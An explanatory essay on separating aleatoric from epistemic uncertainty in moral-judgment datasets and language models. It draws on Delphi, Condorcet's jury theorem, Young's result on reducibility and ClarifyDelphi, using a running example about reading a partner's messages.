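The good scores seem to have come from training on every vote instead of the majority verdict. The Dirichlet layer was not the main reason, because RoBERTa did equally well on the tuning data when Lourie and colleagues gave it an ordinary last layer and trained it on the full vote shares. With either layer, its cross-entropy was 1.027 on the anecdotes and 0.570 on the short dilemmas. These scores can't show whether the predicted spreads were accurate, because cross-entropy depends only on the average of the predicted distribution.

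The floor can include disagreement that more information could remove, because the oracle knows only how people vote on the post as written. If voters divide over Ann only because they make different assumptions about permission, the whole bit still counts towards the floor. The 2.1% of votes that asked for more information confirm that some posts left out something important. They do not show how much of the floor comes from missing facts, because a voter who assumed a missing fact instead of asking for it would have chosen one of the other four verdicts.

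### Later work on language models

Russo and colleagues tested newer models on dilemmas from the same forum, without training them on its votes. They gave each model each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The GPT models were off by 0.25 on average and the Claude models by 0.28. Where people divided almost evenly, the error for the GPT models rose to about 0.34. These results are poor, because the dilemmas ranged fairly uniformly from an even split to unanimity, so guessing an even split every time would also have been off by about 0.25 on average.

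Pooling the answers of different models in a panel reduced the average error somewhat, to 0.22. This method uses disagreement between models to estimate disagreement between people, whereas the entropy formula would count some of the disagreement between models as epistemic. Prompts that listed the values people tend to mention on a topic improved the match by 64.3%, so a good part of the original error came from how the models answered rather than from a limit set by the dilemmas.

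Repeated answers also show how stable a model's verdict is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures the entropy of each of four models' verdicts over 14 runs of the same scenario. It then tests whether this entropy predicts how often changes to the scenario will overturn the verdict from a separate run. The correlations were only moderate, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Entropy is useful for spotting fragile verdicts, but a model can be perfectly stable on a question that divides people.

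*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, an older study, shows why the source of the entropy matters. It introduced MoralChoice, a survey of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. The researchers put each scenario to the models in six forms, using three styles of question and both orders of the two options, which let them separate a model's average uncertainty within one wording from its inconsistency between wordings. Some of the smallest models looked uncertain even about questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, so their uncertainty had little to do with moral difficulty. The small OpenAI models were fairly confident each time but changed their answer when the order of the options or the style of the question changed, while those from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

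A confident answer did not show that a scenario was easy, either. In a scenario the researchers had classed as highly ambiguous, four of the larger models, including GPT-4, firmly preferred refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences gave the models leanings that carried over to ambiguous scenarios.

Kwon and colleagues used dropout to change the behaviour of language models on trolley problems, not just to measure it. They switched off 5% or 10% of the connections in the models' attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. Total entropy and the mutual information between scenario and answer rose, while the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed. At the 10% rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences and seven moved further away. Llama-3.1-70B's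 distance from those preferences fell from 0.703 to 0.550.

The distance compares nine overall preferences, such as the preference for sparing the young, not how people split on particular dilemmas, so this result does not show that the models came to recognise which dilemmas divide people. The answers came to depend more on the scenario, perhaps because dropout weakened fixed habits, such as always choosing "case 1", but the study does not establish this explanation. Confidence also varied more between models than between moral themes.

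Language models also allow a method that earlier classifiers did not. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes how Hou and others generate several clarified versions of an ambiguous prompt and combine the model's outputs on them. Ann might have permission in one version and not in another. The paper classes ambiguity in the input as aleatoric, even though a single question would resolve it in a case like Ann's.

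These studies use similar arithmetic for different purposes. Each varies the conditions under which answers are given and calculates how much of the total entropy comes from that variation, but the meaning of the result depends on what varies.

| What varies | What high mutual information indicates |
|---|---|
| The trained network | Networks disagree about the same item |
| The wording of the question | The model's answer depends on the wording |
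| The scenario | The model's answer depends on the scenario |
| The clarification added to the prompt | The model's answer depends on a detail that the prompt left out |

Only the top row gives the standard epistemic part. A reader who sees "mutual information" in a paper on moral dilemmas needs to check which row the term refers to.

### Checking the estimates against human votes

The best way to check an aleatoric score is against a dataset in which many people have labelled each item. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used photographs of faces, each with ten votes on which of eight emotions the face shows. They trained five networks on only the majority label for each face and applied the entropy formula. They measured disagreement on each of 3,563 test images as the share of votes that did not go to the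 most popular emotion.

The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement, which is impressive because the networks were never trained on divided votes. But the epistemic score also correlated with disagreement, at 0.586. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the aleatoric score was better, but not by much. A single network trained on the full vote distribution did slightly better than either, at 0.671, so anyone who only wants to predict disagreement doesn't need to split the uncertainty.

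The epistemic score is supposed to rise on unfamiliar inputs, but here again it performed much like the aleatoric score. Inoshita and Ueno degraded images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and tested how well each score separated them from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the epistemic score averaged 0.599 and the aleatoric score 0.587. The epistemic score did better on images that did not show a face, reaching 0.754.

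If moral data behave the same way, a developer who buys more labels wherever the epistemic score is high will buy some of them for sentences that people simply disagree about.

The evidence is weaker for emotion in text. The correlation of 0.49 that Inoshita and Ueno reported for Reddit comments came from validation data, which researchers use while developing a model. It fell to 0.336 on the test data. They attribute the drop to chance variation, which is plausible because each correlation was calculated from only 23 or 24 emotions. Simpler methods did worse on the validation data, with 0.290 for a collection of five models and 0.250 for dropout.

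Each data point in that comparison is an emotion, not a comment. The result is some evidence that the model was more uncertain about emotions that people find harder to agree on, but it does not show that the model could pick out the divisive comments. We might learn from a similar result for morals that people disagree more about privacy than about theft, without learning anything about Ann.

In the same study, Inoshita and Ueno tested more directly whether the epistemic part is reducible in practice. They had a model select 500 comments at a time for labelling, over 20 rounds. When it selected the comments with the highest epistemic uncertainty, its final accuracy in three attempts was 30%, 8% and 20%. Selecting comments at random gave about 45% every time. They explain that the model kept selecting examples of rare emotions and neglected the common ones. A high epistemic score was therefore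 a bad guide to which labels would help, at least when the model selected comments in large batches and some categories were rare.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Some of the trouble comes from the definitions. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which assign full probability to opposite answers. In Ann's case, one model predicts that everyone will mark her sentence "wrong", and the other predicts that nobody will.

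If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum in Ann's case, and the entropy formula gives it 1 bit. Other researchers define it by how many models remain plausible, so for them it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. This makes some sense, since a single vote on Ann's sentence would show which model was right. A learner that considers every vote share from 0% to 100% possible would need many votes to become similarly certain, yet the entropy formula gives it only 0.28 bits. A third group measures how far an input lies from the training data. They could not assign a value to Ann's case without knowing how many similar sentences the model had seen.

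The choice of definition could decide how a developer spends a labelling budget. Ranking by disagreement puts the sentence with two opposed models well above the sentence with every share still possible, while ranking by the number of plausible models reverses the order.

Better definitions might not be enough, because the two estimates often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite image experiments by Mucsányi and others that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for aleatoric and epistemic scores across a wide range of methods. The epistemic scores predicted disagreement between annotators about as well as the aleatoric scores did, much as with the photographs of faces.

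A further error is harder to notice because it makes the models agree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, start from a standard result about models that predict a number:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

Noise is the randomness in the data. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different sample of data or a different random start. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth. Comparing models can reveal variance but not an error that all the models share.

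Comparing networks that differ only in their random start may not even reveal all of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues show that this captures only the effect of that randomness. Suppose the population divides evenly on Ann's sentence, but 55 of the 100 people who happened to label it chose "wrong". Five networks trained on those votes may all settle on 55%. Their agreement would not reflect that another 100 people could have voted differently.

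To see what happens to bias, Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods, including ensembles and dropout, on artificial data with a known curve and known noise. The ensembles fitted too smooth a curve in a region where the true curve rose and fell rapidly and data points were few, and their noise estimates included the resulting error. When the data increased from 50 points to 500, their epistemic estimate fell as expected, which made them more confident in the wrong curve, and their aleatoric estimate stayed far too high. The other seven methods gave broadly similar results. These experiments used numerical predictions, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that the main findings also apply to classification.

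For example, suppose half the sentences in a dataset say that someone read a partner's messages *with* permission and half say *without* permission. Annotators unanimously label the "without" sentences as wrong and the "with" sentences as not wrong. Some older text classifiers discard short, common words. If they discard both "with" and "without", every network will receive the same input for every sentence, and with enough data they will all predict a 50% chance of "wrong". The entropy formula will then give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although the annotators agree about every sentence.

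Kirchhof and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to call this part aleatoric, since some use the term for whatever the best model of a given type cannot predict. Combined with the indeterminacy claim, that usage would suggest that because the program ignored the word "without", there is no fact about whether reading a partner's messages was wrong.

Repeated votes on each sentence would expose this mistake, because unanimous votes do not fit a prediction of 50%. The floor that Lourie and colleagues estimated is useful for the same reason. It is estimated from the votes, not from agreement between models, so the gap between a model's score and the floor includes any bias. A dataset with one label per sentence does not allow this check. Its labels would look like coin tosses to anyone using the same kind of classifier, and someone would find the error only by reading the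 sentences or trying a better model.

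## Testing whether the reducible part is moral ignorance

The ignorance claim treats reducible uncertainty as a sign that a moral question has an answer people have yet to find. It works well for conventions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, mention blocking an escalator among the everyday questions an AI system would have to get right. Suppose a model has only three labels on whether it is rude to stand on the left side of the escalators in a particular city. Its networks disagree, so its epistemic uncertainty is high. A few hundred labels from residents would bring the networks into agreement, perhaps at a 95% probability of "rude", and the model would have learned something that newcomers to the city often don't know. Blocking that side is rude because residents expect one another to keep it clear, and their labels report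 this expectation.

However, the convention has to exist before the survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that moral facts constructed by a society can serve as the right answer in a vote, as long as the society constructed them before the vote. If the residents had no custom and made up an answer when asked, the model's uncertainty was not moral ignorance, because there was no moral fact yet.

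The claim also fits a firm moral norm that a dataset barely covers. For example, a community might strongly disapprove of reading a dead relative's diary, but only two of its members have labelled a sentence about it. The model would learn the norm from more labels, but the norm could still be wrong, unless a community's norms determine what is right and wrong.

But the claim is false in its general form. In the version of Ann's case where her partner once told her to use his phone whenever she liked, it may be indeterminate whether he consented. After ten votes, a model is still uncertain whether 30% or 70% of people would mark the act "wrong". More votes would shrink that uncertainty, as they would for any other sentence, because they would reveal the vote share, which has a definite value even if the moral question has no answer. The same is true of a question of pure taste, such as whether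 pistachio ice cream is nicer than vanilla.

A weaker claim still holds. If a moral question has an answer and people's votes are evidence of it, collecting more votes reduces moral ignorance as well as the model's uncertainty.

### When votes are evidence of a moral answer

The best-known result about this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published a theorem about collective decisions in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, each of *n* people gets it right with the same probability *p*, and their answers are independent. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

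$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

| Annotators | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | If 51% | If 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 74% | almost 0% |

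With 101 annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each annotator is right 60% of the time, and wrong about 98% of the time if each is right only 40% of the time. Both groups will usually split about 60 to 40, so nobody could tell them apart from the votes alone. Someone who knew that a group's members were each right only 40% of the time could reverse its majority verdicts and be right about 98% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation with *a* and *b*, in which votes are evidence unless people are equally likely to say "wrong" whether or not the act is wrong.

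In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the theorem to answers on a scale, which is useful for datasets that ask how wrong an act is. They show that the median rating approaches the truth if each person is more likely than not to avoid rating the act too high, and also more likely than not to avoid rating it too low, even if few people get the rating exactly right. But they call the result's assumptions "very unrealistic", mainly because people's judgments are rarely independent and because the circumstances sometimes mislead everyone.

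A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but it would not make their judgments independent, because shared evidence, concepts or assumptions may still lead them to the same mistakes. Suppose a community's moral education is a good guide to 80% of questions, on which each member is right 60% of the time. On the other 20% it misleads them, and each is right only 40% of the time. Each member is right 56% of the time overall, so someone who applied Condorcet's theorem carelessly would conclude that a large enough majority is practically infallible. But a very large majority would be right on nearly all of the 80% and wrong on nearly all of the rest. No number of annotators could raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, and the votes would split about 60 to 40 on both sets of questions. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if people tend to be competent, larger groups do better,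 but their accuracy has a ceiling below 100% whenever the situation might be misleading.

This probably affects moral judgments more than it affects guesses about an ox's weight, since annotators may have grown up with the same religion, laws and stories.

Condorcet's theorem, like the earlier calculation, assumes there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum note that this is awkward for people who want the public to decide what values AI systems should follow. One reason to consult the public is uncertainty about whether such questions have objective answers, but anyone who defends the results with a jury theorem has to assume that they do. Someone who preferred to consult only experts could also appeal to the same theorem.

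### Unanimous error

*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the paper on Delphi, compares its approach with a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. The paper suggests that if there are objective moral truths, refining and filtering such judgments may lead to them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. It also acknowledges that crowdworkers can share prejudices, which a model would then learn.

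Talat and colleagues illustrate this problem with discrimination against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe. Talat and colleagues consider this discrimination unethical, but in some areas most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on judgments from those areas could easily inherit those views.

Suppose every annotator in such an area marks the sentence "He refused to rent his flat to a Roma family" as "not wrong". Each network then gives "wrong" a probability close to zero, so the total uncertainty and both of its parts are close to zero. If the refusal was wrong, the model is completely ignorant of that despite having almost no epistemic uncertainty. More labels from the same people would only make it more confident. A developer who looked for moral ignorance by ranking sentences by epistemic uncertainty would find this one at the bottom of the list.

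We can't dismiss such cases as rare or confined to bigots. Talat and colleagues expect future generations to look back on our moral judgments much as we look back on those of the past, so people today probably share some errors that hardly anyone would think to question.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Robin Young proves a related result about prediction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The proof uses a simple construction.

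1. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, *J*.
2. Examples can come from two regions. In region 0, each label is the result of a fresh coin toss that has nothing to do with *J*. In region 1, every label equals *J*.
3. All the training data come from region 0, and the model has to predict a label in region 1.

The training data carry no information about *J*, so the best possible prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knew *J* would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. More examples from region 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from region 1 would remove it.

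Here the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual definition, so no way of classifying uncertainty can respect both in every case. The measure is the mutual information between *J* and the label, which is 1 bit. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, which is zero here. Under that definition the bit is aleatoric, yet the formula gives an aleatoric part of zero.

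One might reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by data of some kind. Young expects that most practitioners would say this if asked, but argues that their systems often rely on the stricter definition. Some programs, for instance, request more examples from the same source when epistemic uncertainty is high. The reply would also require researchers to say which data they mean, and there would be three kinds of uncertainty instead of two.

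| Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | The result of a fresh toss in region 0 |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The bias of the coin in region 0, if the model did not know it was fair |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The hidden result *J* |

Young also considers a noisier version, in which labels in region 1 match *J* only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.53 bits and the aleatoric part 0.47 bits. Ten labels from region 1 would bring the epistemic part below 0.01 bits, but labels from region 0 would still not reduce it. Real datasets may contain a few relevant examples, but these help only if there are enough of them. If one example in a million comes from region 1, a batch of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none.

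Extra data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose two coins have landed in separate boxes, and you want to know how the second one landed. Looking at the first would not help. Then a reliable witness tells you that the two coins match. You are still completely unsure about the second coin, but looking at the first would now settle the matter, so the bit of uncertainty has gone from aleatoric to epistemic. Young gives a general formula for how much a new observation *Z* reduces the epistemic uncertainty about a label *Y*:

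$$\text{reduction} = I(J;Z) - I(J;Z\mid Y).$$

The first term is the information that *Z* carries about the hidden fact, given the data already collected. The second is the information *Z* would carry if we also knew *Y*. In the two-coin example, *J* is the first coin, *Y* is the second and *Z* is the witness's report. The first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit, so the "reduction" is an increase of 1 bit. Whenever an observation carries no information about *J* by itself, the reduction is zero or negative.

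Comparing several networks would not reveal any of this. Young trained sets of eight small networks on the noisier version of the problem, where the true epistemic part stayed at 0.53 bits throughout. The estimate based on the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end. The networks came to agree because good training led them all to the best prediction, which was 50%. In a set that represented the uncertainty correctly, about half the networks would have predicted 10% and the rest 90%. Checking the networks' calibration would not help either, since each label occurs exactly 50% of the time.

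Disagreement can also be much too high. If networks have more adjustable weights than their data can determine, each one keeps some trace of its random starting point. Young shows that in a simple linear model, the variance between the networks' predictions grows with the square of the spread of their starting weights. A developer who makes the starting weights ten times as spread out gets a hundred times the variance, although nothing about the problem has changed.

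Young does not discuss morality, so applying these results to it requires an inference. Let *J* be whether Ann did wrong, and let region 0 be the judgments of a community whose members would say the same thing about her whether or not she did. More of their votes would give no evidence about *J*, though another source might. This case is extreme, because most communities' judgments probably depend at least somewhat on what is right. But sensitivity on most questions would not help with those on which the whole community is misled.

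The moral case is harder than Young's in two ways. First, a label from region 1 reveals *J*, but nobody can look up whether Ann did wrong. Second, Young's model has to predict something that depends on *J*, so a correct calculation would show that it is missing a bit of information. But a model that predicts votes on Ann's sentence has no epistemic uncertainty about the next vote once it has learned the vote share, so even a perfect calculation would not indicate that anyone is ignorant of the moral answer.

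### Argument, consistency and experience

MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that should change how confident a person is in at least one fundamental moral proposition. It can be an argument, an intuition, an experience or knowledge of a moral fact. Other people's votes could also qualify, but only if one has reason to think that they tend to match the right answer.

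In one of their examples, the head of a charitable foundation is 99% sure that moving hens out of cages has no moral value. She has not read what philosophers have written about animals, but she believes their majority opinion is right about moral issues 90% of the time. If she finds the philosophical arguments favour the hens, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 99 by 0.9/0.1, which gives 9 to 99, a probability of about 8.3%. If the arguments go against the hens, her 1% should fall to about 0.11%. Favourable arguments would raise it only to 2.9% if the reliability were 75%, and would leave it at 1% if the reliability were 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for a single vote on Ann's sentence, so the philosophers' opinion has no advantage over an annotator's unless it is more reliable.

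Nobody can measure that reliability directly. As a rough substitute, MacAskill and colleagues suggest asking how often previous study has led people to change their minds for good reasons. They partly accept the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may show that people were overconfident, not that they learned something. But they reply that conformity and self-interest also make people too slow to change their moral views, and that anyone who studies ethics will meet arguments they would otherwise have missed.

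They add that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. This may be due to the arguments. But philosophers also read many of the same books and learn from one another, so their agreement, like that of any other group of annotators, may partly reflect shared errors.

Consistency across cases is a more promising source of moral information, because one can check it without knowing the answers. Dietrich and List show that majority opinions can contradict one another even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three annotators answer the following questions.

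| | Is it always wrong to read a partner's messages without permission? | Did Ann lack permission? | Did Ann do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that predicts the majority answer to each question will learn all three answers, and if a larger group divides in the same proportions, more labels will only confirm them. But the three answers can't all be true. Comparing them reveals this, but collecting more votes on each question separately would not.

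Dietrich and List also prove that, under the ideal conditions in which majorities approach the truth, such contradictions become less likely as groups grow. If contradictions persist among thousands of annotators, those conditions must fail for at least one of the questions, but we can't tell which one from the contradictions alone. A perfectly consistent community can also still be wrong about everything.

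Philosophers deal with conflicts like this through reflective equilibrium, revising their judgments about cases, their general principles or their background theories until they fit together. Rawls adopted this method twenty years after the procedure that Delphi's makers cite. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help by pointing out inconsistent judgments and inventing counterexamples, but warns that their fluency does not make them morally reliable. It also describes human preferences as evidence for how AI systems should behave, but not the final standard.

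Experience may matter too. An annotator whose own partner has secretly read their messages may understand the harm better than others do, but may also find it harder to be fair to Ann.

Developers could therefore collect different labels, such as judgments from people who have heard the best arguments on each side, compared several related cases or been in a similar position. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion gives each person more evidence while making everyone rely on the same evidence. The resulting judgments will probably be better informed but less independent, so a large majority may support a view less strongly than it appears to.

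### Must moral uncertainty be resolvable?

Some writers on AI hold that some observation must be able to resolve moral uncertainty. The Alignment Forum's page on moral uncertainty (Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a morally uncertain AI system as one with an uncertain utility function. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and this system's values depend on facts it does not know. In a deliberately odd example, eating cake is worth 8 units if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he did not, so the system would have a reason to study the assassination.

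According to the page, this kind of uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Suppose the correct utility function is *U*<sub>1</sub> if a coin landed heads and *U*<sub>2</sub> if it landed tails, but someone tossed the coin inside a sealed box and then destroyed it. If the system believes it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it were certain of a single utility function, 0.5*U*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*U*<sub>2</sub>.

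For instance, suppose reading a partner's messages is worth −10 under *U*<sub>1</sub> and 4 under *U*<sub>2</sub>, and leaving the phone alone is worth 0 under both. The mixture values reading the messages at −3, so the system leaves the phone alone. A system that was certain of the value −3 would do the same. The two systems would behave differently only if the coin had survived, because the uncertain system would then have a reason to look in the box before deciding.

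This is correct as a claim about behaviour if the system maximises expected utility and the two utility functions share a scale. For moral theories that only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. It scores an option by the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it. The score depends on which other options are available, so a system that followed this rule would not always behave as if it had one fixed utility function.

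But even if unresolvable uncertainty makes no difference to behaviour, it may still be ignorance. The coin landed one way or the other, and nobody knows which. A system that is ignorant of this fact can behave exactly like one for which there is no fact to know. Irreducible moral ignorance therefore seems possible, and some philosophers think that vagueness produces it all the time. So the ignorance claim could not define moral ignorance either.

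It is also unclear what should count as an observation. *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes uncertainty about how to describe one's own values, uncertainty that more knowledge of the world would remove, and conflict between basic values, such as loyalty to a friend and the common good. Perhaps no imaginable state of the world would answer a question about conflicting values, though according to the post a persuasive argument might still settle the conflict. If hearing or thinking of an argument counts as an observation, the resolvability claim is quite easy to satisfy. If it doesn't, the claim is too strict, because people can resolve some uncertainty without learning anything new about the world, for example by calculating whether 8,633 is a prime number.

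One reader of the post preferred to describe a person with conflicting values as "not finished computing". The reader cited models of the brain in which random fluctuations eventually break any deadlock and produce a decision. The author replied that people can act and still be torn about whether they did the right thing. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that if uncertainty can be resolved, it must have been ignorance. Random fluctuations in the brain or a clever but bad argument could end a person's uncertainty even if there was no answer to find.

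### A check on the claim

Before describing a model's uncertainty as moral ignorance, a developer should name something that would change the answer and test whether it changes the uncertainty. The thing named has to be something like an argument, a comparison with other cases or an experience. If it is a plain fact, such as whether Ann's partner had agreed, the ignorance is not moral.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, provide a way to measure the response. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an experiment could reduce, so it depends on which experiments are available. For a language model, an experiment can consist of adding some context *C* to the prompt. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer *Y* is

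$$I(Y;C)=H[p(Y)]-\sum_c p(c)\,H[p(Y\mid c)].$$

Suppose everyone knows that Ann had no permission and had good reason to suspect an affair, and a model gives "wrong" a probability of 50%. Its developers think the answer depends on whether such a suspicion outweighs a partner's privacy. They arrange a careful debate on that question and consider each side equally likely to have the better arguments. If the model would move to 80% after a good case for privacy and to 20% after a good case for the suspicion, entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.72 bits either way, an expected reduction of 0.28 bits. Ten thousand more votes from an evenly divided community would have reduced the uncertainty by almost nothing.

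This measure can't detect a confident error, because the expected reduction is never larger than the entropy the model starts with. That entropy was close to zero in the case of the landlord who turned away a Roma family. To test a case like that, developers would have to give the model the arguments directly and see whether its answer changes. An increase in its uncertainty would be a good sign.

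If the uncertainty does not respond, it is hard to know why. Young devised a statistical test for whether more data are relevant to a hidden fact. If the data are irrelevant, the true epistemic part cannot fall as they accumulate, so a clear fall shows that they are relevant. The test gave the right result in all twenty of Young's trials, ten with relevant data and ten without. But failing to see a fall does not show that the data are irrelevant, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also requires an accurate estimate of the epistemic part. Such an estimate is possible in artificial problems, but disagreement between ordinary networks does not provide one.

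A change in the answer can also be misleading, since a bad argument may sway a model or an annotator as much as a good one. Developers could check for this by trying arguments with a known flaw. If the flawed arguments change the answer just as much, the change is not evidence that the model lacked moral information. If only the good arguments change it, moral ignorance is a more plausible explanation, but the developers would still need a reason to think the question has an answer.

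## Separating missing facts, differences between people and passing fluctuation

The indeterminacy claim is about annotators who would stay divided however many took part. Such a division can have ordinary causes. The annotators may have pictured different facts, they may have different values, or many of them may waver and change their answer from day to day. Any of these could produce a permanent 50–50 vote on "Ann read her partner's messages", and a model that learned the vote would show one bit of aleatoric uncertainty whichever the cause. But the causes have different implications for the moral question, so it matters how much of the uncertainty comes from each.

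### Irreducible given the recorded features

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on how the case is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two groups of points that overlap when plotted by a single measurement. A new point in the overlap could belong to either group, and collecting more points would not settle which. Adding a second measurement separates the groups and removes the uncertainty. They quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote that an uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly points out that what is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

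In Ann's case, permission plays the part of the second measurement. For a sentence *x*, let *Y* be an annotator's answer and let *C* be some context that affects the answer but does not appear in the sentence. Then

$$H(Y\mid x)=H(Y\mid x,C)+I(Y;C\mid x).$$

The left side is the entropy of the answer given the text. The next term is the average entropy that would remain if the model also knew the context, and the last term is the mutual information between the answer and the context.

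Suppose half the annotators assumed that Ann had standing permission to read her partner's messages, and half assumed that she did not.

| Assumption | Share of annotators | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Standing permission | 50% | 10% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Not recorded | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

If the dataset makers state the fact and get these splits, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits came from missing context. In the earlier example of two models that disagreed, the entropy formula classed the same amount as epistemic. Here it would class the 0.53 bits as aleatoric, because every well-trained model would predict 50% from the text without the fact.

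Context reduces entropy on average but can increase it in a particular case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a property whose recorded features make a sale very unlikely. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the probability of a sale closer to one half. The same can happen with moral judgments. Suppose 90% of annotators picture Ann as merely nosy and all mark her "wrong", while the other 10% imagine that she feared her partner was suicidal and divide evenly. The overall vote is 95% "wrong", which has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Once we know what each annotator imagined, the average entropy falls to 0.1 bits, but the entropy for the suicide version is 1 bit. So when a fact is missing, a near-unanimous vote can also hide a hard case.

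Extra features also require extra data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes this as more empty space between data points. If ten yes-or-no facts about Ann might matter, her sentence has 1,024 fuller versions, and with only a hundred votes, most versions would have none. Collecting more labels could then reduce some of the uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

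Adding features has no obvious stopping point. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat a coin toss as irreducibly uncertain except to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the position and motion of every particle. A demon who knew each annotator's history and mood could presumably predict every vote on Ann's sentence, leaving no entropy. Anyone defending the indeterminacy claim therefore has to say which features count.

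A natural answer is that the model should have all the morally relevant facts about the case, which would include Ann's lack of permission but not an annotator's headache. But people disagree about which facts are relevant. Some would think it matters that Ann's partner had read her messages the year before, and others would call that no excuse. So anyone deciding how much of the label noise is irreducible has to make some moral judgments themselves.

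### Evidence that descriptions leave out facts

The short descriptions used in moral datasets leave out a great deal. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a system that asks for the missing facts. They first asked crowdworkers, five for each of 6,425 situations, what they would want to know before giving advice. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked about the quality of the service, one asked what the people had done, and one asked whether the tipper could afford it. More than one worker wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations.

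They then trained a model to ask questions whose answers would make the biggest difference to the verdict. For each question, a second model generates two answers, one that should make the act look better and one that should make it look worse. The system adds each answer to the description and runs Delphi on both versions, which gives two probability distributions over "bad", "ok" and "good". The question earns a reward equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions *P* and *Q*:

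$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left[\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right]-\tfrac12 H[P]-\tfrac12 H[Q].$$

This is the mutual information from the context identity, for a context with two equally likely values. If Delphi's verdicts on Ann split 90–10 without permission and 10–90 with it, asking about permission would give 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, while asking what day it was would probably give almost none.

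Pyatkin and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the questions for 500 new situations. Their system produced more relevant and informative questions than the alternatives. It also more often produced questions for which the workers could think of an answer that would reverse their own judgment. However, the reward depends on Delphi's reactions, and Delphi may react to details that people would ignore.

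The reward also treats both answers as equally likely, even when one is far-fetched. Asking whether Ann's partner was planning a bombing would score well, since a "yes" would change most people's minds. But if only one annotator in a thousand had imagined a bombing, this context could account for at most 0.011 bits of their disagreement.

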